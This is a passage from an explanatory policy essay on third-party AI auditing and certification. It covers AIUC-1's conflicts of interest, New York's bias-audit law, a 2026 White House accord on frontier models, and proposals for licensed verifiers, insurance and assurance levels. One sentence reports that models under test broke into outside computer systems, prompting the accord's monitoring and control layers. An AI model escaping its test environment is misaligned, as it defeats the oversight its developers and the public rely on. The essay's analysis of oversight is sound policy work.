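The founders support their case with historical examples, the earliest of which is the fire insurance company that Benjamin Franklin helped found in Philadelphia in 1752. It inspected houses before insuring them. Because it was a mutual company, the policyholders owned it and shared its losses, so each had a direct reason to want the others' houses inspected honestly. The company later stopped insuring houses with trees in front, and in 1784 a competitor opened that would insure them, so even then a strict insurer could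 lose customers to one that accepted more risk.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products, is a closer precedent. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, started it in Chicago in 1894 (Kvist says 1900) with money from fire insurers. The insurers needed to know which products would start fires because they paid for the damage. This supports the claim that insurers will fund honest testing when they bear the losses.

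Unlike AIUC, UL ran as a non-profit for more than a century and did not sell insurance or earn commissions on policies. Manufacturers came to pay for its tests, which created the usual conflict of interest, but insurers and local building inspectors had their own reasons to notice if its mark became unreliable. UL's history suggests that a client-paid tester can work well when powerful organisations that rely on its mark watch it, but it does not show what happens when the tester also earns money from the insurance.

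"It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," Kvist told Goldman. Toyota doesn't usually pay for it either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers set up in 1959, buys most of the cars it crashes from dealers and publishes both good and bad results. By contrast, a vendor pays for its own AIUC-1 tests and doesn't have to tell anyone if it gives up after the first round.

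Dattani also credited insurers' crash testing with leading to airbags. Insurers did campaign for airbags, but they relied heavily on government regulation, which the founders describe as hard to get right. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favour in 1983. Congress later made airbags compulsory.

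### Korman's and Zeltser's objections

According to Zeltser and Mindgard, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it writes the standard, runs the tests, grants the certificate and sells the insurance. Each sale leads to the next, so a failed test could cost AIUC a certification fee, a renewal and an insurance commission.

AIUC has another conflict of interest because it helps vendors choose safeguards and then tests whether they work. ISO rules keep certifiers from selling such advice, but those rules do not apply to AIUC-1. Schellman, by contrast, says it acts only as an assessor and never as an adviser. AIUC's help can benefit a small vendor that may not know how to fix the problems the tests find, but a separate consultant could provide the same help without also assessing the result.

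Zeltser adds two objections that he also makes to SOC 2. The first is that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so vendors can decide for themselves what counts as one and submit whichever product suits them. The airline's supplier could certify an agent that only answers questions about baggage, then advertise the certificate to customers who want the agent that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, data and model versions the audit covered.

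AIUC seems to recognise this problem. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, it recommended that assessments of high-risk AI reach a conclusion about each deployment. Kvist says the company is experimenting with certificates for individual deployments. A bank would learn much more from testing the agent with its own customer data and policies than from a general certificate.

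Zeltser's other objection is that the vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business. This matters less for AIUC-1 than for SOC 2, because AIUC runs the technical tests whichever firm the vendor picks. An auditor that copied its reports from a template, as Delve's auditors allegedly did, could not make up the test results on its own. But a lenient AIUC would affect every certificate, so AIUC-1 would benefit from back-checks like those in Gujarat.

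### How much of the losses does AIUC bear?

The founders' reply to these objections depends on how much a bad certificate would cost AIUC. In Zeltser's summary, they argue that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. That is not quite right, because AIUC is not an insurer and has no money of its own set aside for claims. Dattani said it would become a managing general agent, a firm that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers.

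AIUC's partner insurers pay the claims. Mindgard cites unnamed media reports that Beazley, a British insurer, is one of them. AIUC keeps a commission on premiums and may earn another if claims are low. Dattani said that after large losses AIUC would be paid much less or nothing. Neither he nor Kvist gave a percentage, and AIUC's share does not appear to be public.

The share matters a great deal. Suppose certifying an agent that should have failed earns the certifier 40 in fees and commissions and adds 100 in expected insurance losses. The second column below assumes every certified vendor buys the insurance. Because the insurance is optional, the third column assumes only half do.

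| Share of losses the certifier bears | Gain if all vendors are insured | Average gain if half are insured |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 35 |
| 40% | 0 | 20 |
| 100% | −60 | −10 |

A certifier that bears 10% of the losses gains 30 from each lax certificate, while one that bears all of them loses 60. If every vendor is insured, the certifier has a financial reason to refuse the bad agent only if it bears more than 40% of the losses. If half are insured, that threshold rises to 80%, because neither the certifier nor the carrier pays for a failure at an uninsured vendor.

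A commission tied to profit also stops penalizing AIUC for further losses once the carrier's profit is gone. Suppose a carrier collects 1,000 in premiums, spends 300 on expenses and pays AIUC a fifth of any profit. If claims are 500, the profit is 200 and AIUC gets 40. If claims are 700, the carrier breaks even and AIUC gets nothing. If claims are 1,700, the carrier loses 1,000, but AIUC still owes nothing. AIUC therefore has the least incentive to prevent rare disasters, which could account for most of the harm. Kvist says nobody yet knows how large the worst AI losses will be.

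The threat of losing the carriers could offset some of this. Kvist said that after large losses insurers would stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business. In the example with a 10% share, a lax certificate earns 30. If it also raises the chance of losing the carriers by one percentage point, it loses money on average for any certifier whose future business is worth more than 3,000, or 75 certification fees. AIUC's investors presumably expect its future business to be worth far more than that, so the threat gives AIUC a stronger reason to be strict than the commission does. But the threat works only if carriers can tell that a certificate was lax. An agent can run for years before anyone exploits a fault, and a startup that needs customers now may care less about claims that arrive later.

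Competition could also weaken the threat. *Armilla AI*, from Lloyd's, describes a Canadian firm that also arranges AI insurance and calls itself the first of its kind. If certifiers compete for vendors and carriers compete for premiums, a lenient certifier may find a carrier willing to take the risk for a while.

The carriers are in the best position to test the founders' theory, because they pay the claims and can demand evidence as a condition of doing business. They could hire another firm to repeat a random sample of AIUC's tests. Once they have enough policies, they could also compare agents that do similar work for similar numbers of customers, and check whether those that did better in the tests led to fewer and smaller claims. To learn whether certification itself helps, they would also need claims data from comparable uncertified agents, which they will not have if they insure only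 certified ones.

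## Governments that rely on private AI auditors

AIUC-1 certification is voluntary for vendors of AI agents, but a government can make audits compulsory and still leave the work to private firms, as Gujarat did for polluting plants. New York City has required private audits of hiring software since 2023. The White House has since asked developers of the most powerful AI models to hire outside assessors, but without a law that requires it.

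### What New York's bias audits calculate

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, as CIO Dive reported. The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

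The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then calculates an impact ratio for each:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 180 of 900 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67. Auditors often flag a ratio below 0.80, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*. This threshold is the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from American discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, though a rejected candidate might sue under other laws.

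The ratio does not measure whether the tool chose the right people, and the audit does not cover age or disability. The hiring software in the ISO/IEC 42001 example, which wrongly rejected 40% of qualified older applicants, could still have perfect ratios for sex and race.

An audit may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. If the tool selects 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,900 of 10,000 women across these employers, the impact ratio for women is 0.95. One of them might have selected 150 of 500 men and only 75 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.5, but its candidates would see the pooled figure. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the impact ratio itself among the law's weak points. They work for Eticas.ai, an audit firm that developed software for these audits.

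### Who counts as independent

Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, if it works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or if it has a financial interest in either. These rules would keep AIUC from auditing a tool whose safeguards it had helped design. But the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor, and no accreditor has to check that the auditor is competent.

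The city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Three firms produced more than half of the published audits, according to *Local Law 144 statistics*, so their habits may matter as much as the official rules.

### How employers can decide that the law does not apply

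The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's narrow definition, the tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a conclusion people reached by other means. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside a CV and an interview can conclude that none of these applies, and does not have to report its reasoning to anyone.

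*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this discretion as "unfettered" and notes that only 19 audits appeared in the law's first six months. That September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* described an earlier search that had found results from five companies.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) describe a more systematic search in *Null Compliance*. They sent 155 student investigators to look for the audit reports and candidate notices that a job applicant should be able to find at 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

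The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Outsiders can't tell these employers from violators because the report is missing in each case, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". This makes the law hard to enforce from outside.

Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had more reason to decide that the law did not cover them. Suppose 100 employers each commission an audit, of which 60 have good results and 40 have bad ones. If half of the employers with good results and 5% of those with bad results publish, the public sees 30 good audits and two bad ones. About 94% of the published audits look good, compared with 60% of all the audits.

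The reports also did little for the job seekers they were meant to inform. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, concluded that job seekers could not be expected to find the reports or use them.

### The State Comptroller's review

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the audit in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which is one of the three firms with the most published audits and would gain business from stricter enforcement.

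The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The word "potential" is warranted because the staff faced the same difficulty as the students. The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

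DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the compliance reviews. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations. More inspections should help, but the department would find more if employers also had to register their tools and explain why they consider any exempt.

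The Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law, and Wright and colleagues examined what employers disclosed. Neither measured whether hiring became less biased, so there is much better evidence of weak adoption of Local Law 144 than of any effect on harm. No one has to act on the ratio that New York's auditors calculate, whereas Gujarat's auditors had to deal with a regulator that could close a plant.

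### The White House accord

For the most powerful AI models (frontier models), the US government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred term for AI). The accord followed a series of incidents in which models under test got into outside computer systems.

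The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including its potential for cyberattacks and for biological or chemical harm
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks whether they work
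- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) treats it as a formal endorsement of self-regulation that leaves room for a law later. The seal programmes of the 1990s also helped persuade American regulators to hold off on a privacy law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

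The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each company will also aim to convene its board committee by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

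The deadline for hiring auditors thus falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards for the controls. That could be useful if the auditors criticise drafts, but it could also leave them assessing rules they helped to write. Their task is also unclear. Under the accord, auditors check whether controls are working, but under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire them "to monitor model safety". These tasks differ because a developer's controls could all work as designed while its model remained dangerous in a way that no control addressed.

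A New York bias auditor at least has a formula to apply, while assessors of frontier AI have no agreed equivalent. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and reports little agreement about which risks matter most or how they might arise.

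### Schellman's objection

Avani Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but argues that it does not define who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and agree on a scope that left out the main risks.

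An article under her name discloses that Schellman sells such assessments. She suggests remedies including minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent reviews of assessors' work, all of which would favour established firms like hers over new competitors. Her criticism is still correct. The accord would allow the firm that helped design the controls to assess them, which New York's rules on independence would prohibit despite their many gaps.

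Her remedies would also let the developer choose and pay its assessor. Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it, and similar formal safeguards failed under Gujarat's old system.

### Who would choose the assessor?

Reformers have proposed several ways to make private assessments more reliable. They differ mostly in who has power over the assessor.

| Approach | Selects the assessor | Pays | Checks the assessor's work | Can dismiss the assessor |
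|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Developer | Developer | Nobody specified | Developer |
| Licensed verifiers | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Government | Developer; government can revoke the licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer, which bears the losses | Insurer |
| Assurance levels | Developer, under standard terms | Developer, unless a better model emerges | A proposed "auditor of auditors" | Developer; the new body can revoke accreditation |
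| UK roadmap | Client | Client | Mainly the profession | Client |

### Licensed verification organisations

Under the leading American proposal, the state would set safety outcomes and license private "independent verification organisations" to certify that developers meet them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea as "regulatory markets", and the policy writer Dean Ball and the non-profit Fathom have promoted versions of it. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarises the case for it: officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, fixed rules soon go out of date, and competing verifiers could keep up better.

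Lawmakers have taken up the idea in several places.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House in July 2026; not law |
| California | SB 813 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body | Failed in the 2026 session |
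| Connecticut | A pilot lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certification would help a company in court | Became law in spring 2026 |
| Virginia | A state commission will study the model | Study ordered |

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which already had a section on independent verification.

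The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Competition would then reward the verifiers developers like, which may not be the ones that find the most faults. Europe's notified bodies also needed official approval and competed for manufacturers' fees in much the same way.

The small number of developers could make matters worse. If five verifiers shared six frontier developers, most would have a single client, and losing it would end their income from this work. On the other hand, having few verifiers gives developers less room to shop around. In the medical-device example, cutting the number of certifiers from 75 to five would lower the chance of finding a willing one from about 98% to about 23%.

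Supporters can reply that a government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence, while SOC 2 auditors' customers have no such power. But officials would first have to notice the leniency, and the argument for private verifiers is based on officials' lack of expertise. The threat is more credible if the government hires a few experts to repeat a random sample of the verifiers' tests, which takes far fewer people than assessing every model.

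An auditor's mistake can do more harm when a certificate protects the developer from lawsuits. Under a law like SB 813, a lenient certificate could mislead customers and also weaken an injured person's claim. Washington State's law on card breaches similarly exempts a firm from liability if it has passed an assessment, even if the assessor was wrong. Connecticut's version is more cautious because a certificate would help a developer defend itself but would not shield it completely.

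### Compulsory liability insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would instead make liability insurance compulsory for developers. Unlike AIUC, the insurers would pay claims themselves, so they would have a reason to hire strict assessors and replace lenient ones. Developers would still choose their insurers and look for low premiums, but an insurer that offered a low premium to a dangerous developer would eventually lose money.

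Relying on insurers to demand safeguards works least well for the disasters that worry people most, because every policy caps what the insurer pays. Suppose that each year a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion. The larger disaster accounts for $100 million of the $110 million in expected annual damage. With a policy limit of $1 billion, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year for the smaller disaster and only $1 million for the larger one. A safeguard that halved the chance of the larger disaster would save society an average of $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000. If the safeguard cost $5 million a year, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

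A law could set higher limits or make developers share the largest losses, as American nuclear operators do. Each nuclear site must carry about $500 million in insurance, and every reactor operator must contribute if an accident costs more. This gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. The shared fund also has a limit, so AI developers under a similar scheme would still need some other check on the worst risks. Insurers might also refuse to cover frontier developers, and an insurance requirement would then amount to a ban unless the government sold the insurance.

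### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Another weakness is that readers of an audit seldom know how much the auditor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by proposing four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and examines the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At level 4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

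Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. PIP's certifier would have needed something like level 4 to be sure what gel the implants contained, so even level 2 could miss a determined fraud.

The paper also recommends that audit findings expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change. A change to a model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days, but an AIUC-1 certificate lasts a year, with tests every quarter.

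Developers would generally keep choosing and paying their auditors, though standard contract terms would make it harder to shop for a favourable one. The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. An "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects the auditors of American public companies. That precedent is mixed, because the board's inspectors found fault with BF Borgers, yet the firm carried on for years.

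An audit's level describes how deeply the auditor looked, but buyers could mistake it for a safety grade. A developer whose level 2 audit found serious faults might appear safer than one with a clean level 1 audit. The paper proposes a standard report that states the level separately from the scope, the conclusions and the reasons for them. This would help people who read the report, as long as the public version keeps the important findings. Under the proposal, companies could publish a redacted summary and give the full report to their boards and, in some cases, regulators.

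Many of the paper's contributors have a stake in the market it describes, including staff of AIUC, Fathom, UL Solutions and several organisations that test AI models. According to the paper, however, contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

The audit levels would be most useful if someone other than the developer decided which level was required. The paper suggests that governments write audit requirements into their own purchases of AI, with stricter ones for health and defence. A defence ministry could demand a level 2 audit and choose the auditor, which would remove the developer's main source of influence without a new law. This approach would protect only the systems the government buys, but a developer that passed an audit for one customer could show the results to others.

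### Britain's plan to build a profession

Britain has focused on the supply of competent auditors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) estimates that 524 companies worked in British AI assurance in 2024 and added about £1 billion to the economy. It projects growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes barriers to AI adoption. Independent third-party firms make up a fairly small part of the market.

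The roadmap proposes improving the profession first, through a voluntary code of ethics, agreed skills and eventually a scheme to certify or register individual auditors. It also promises £11 million for new assurance methods. None of this would require developers to be audited, and clients would still choose, pay and replace their auditors. A professional body might expel an auditor for misconduct, but clients could still hire that person unless a law or a major customer required membership.

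If a government measures success by the size of the assurance industry, it may get more certificates without reducing risk. TRUSTe's seal, for example, sold well even though the sites that carried it tended to be less trustworthy. The roadmap presents assurance mainly as a way to encourage businesses to adopt AI by increasing confidence. If confidence rises faster than safety, the policy will have promoted safety theater, even if it meets its economic goals.

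The best defence of the British plan is that compulsory audits need competent auditors. Europe tightened its rules for medical devices before it had enough notified bodies, then had to let products with old certificates stay on the market for years. Training auditors first could avoid that problem, and a government could make audits compulsory later. But firms used to choosing their own auditors would then have a reason to resist losing that choice.
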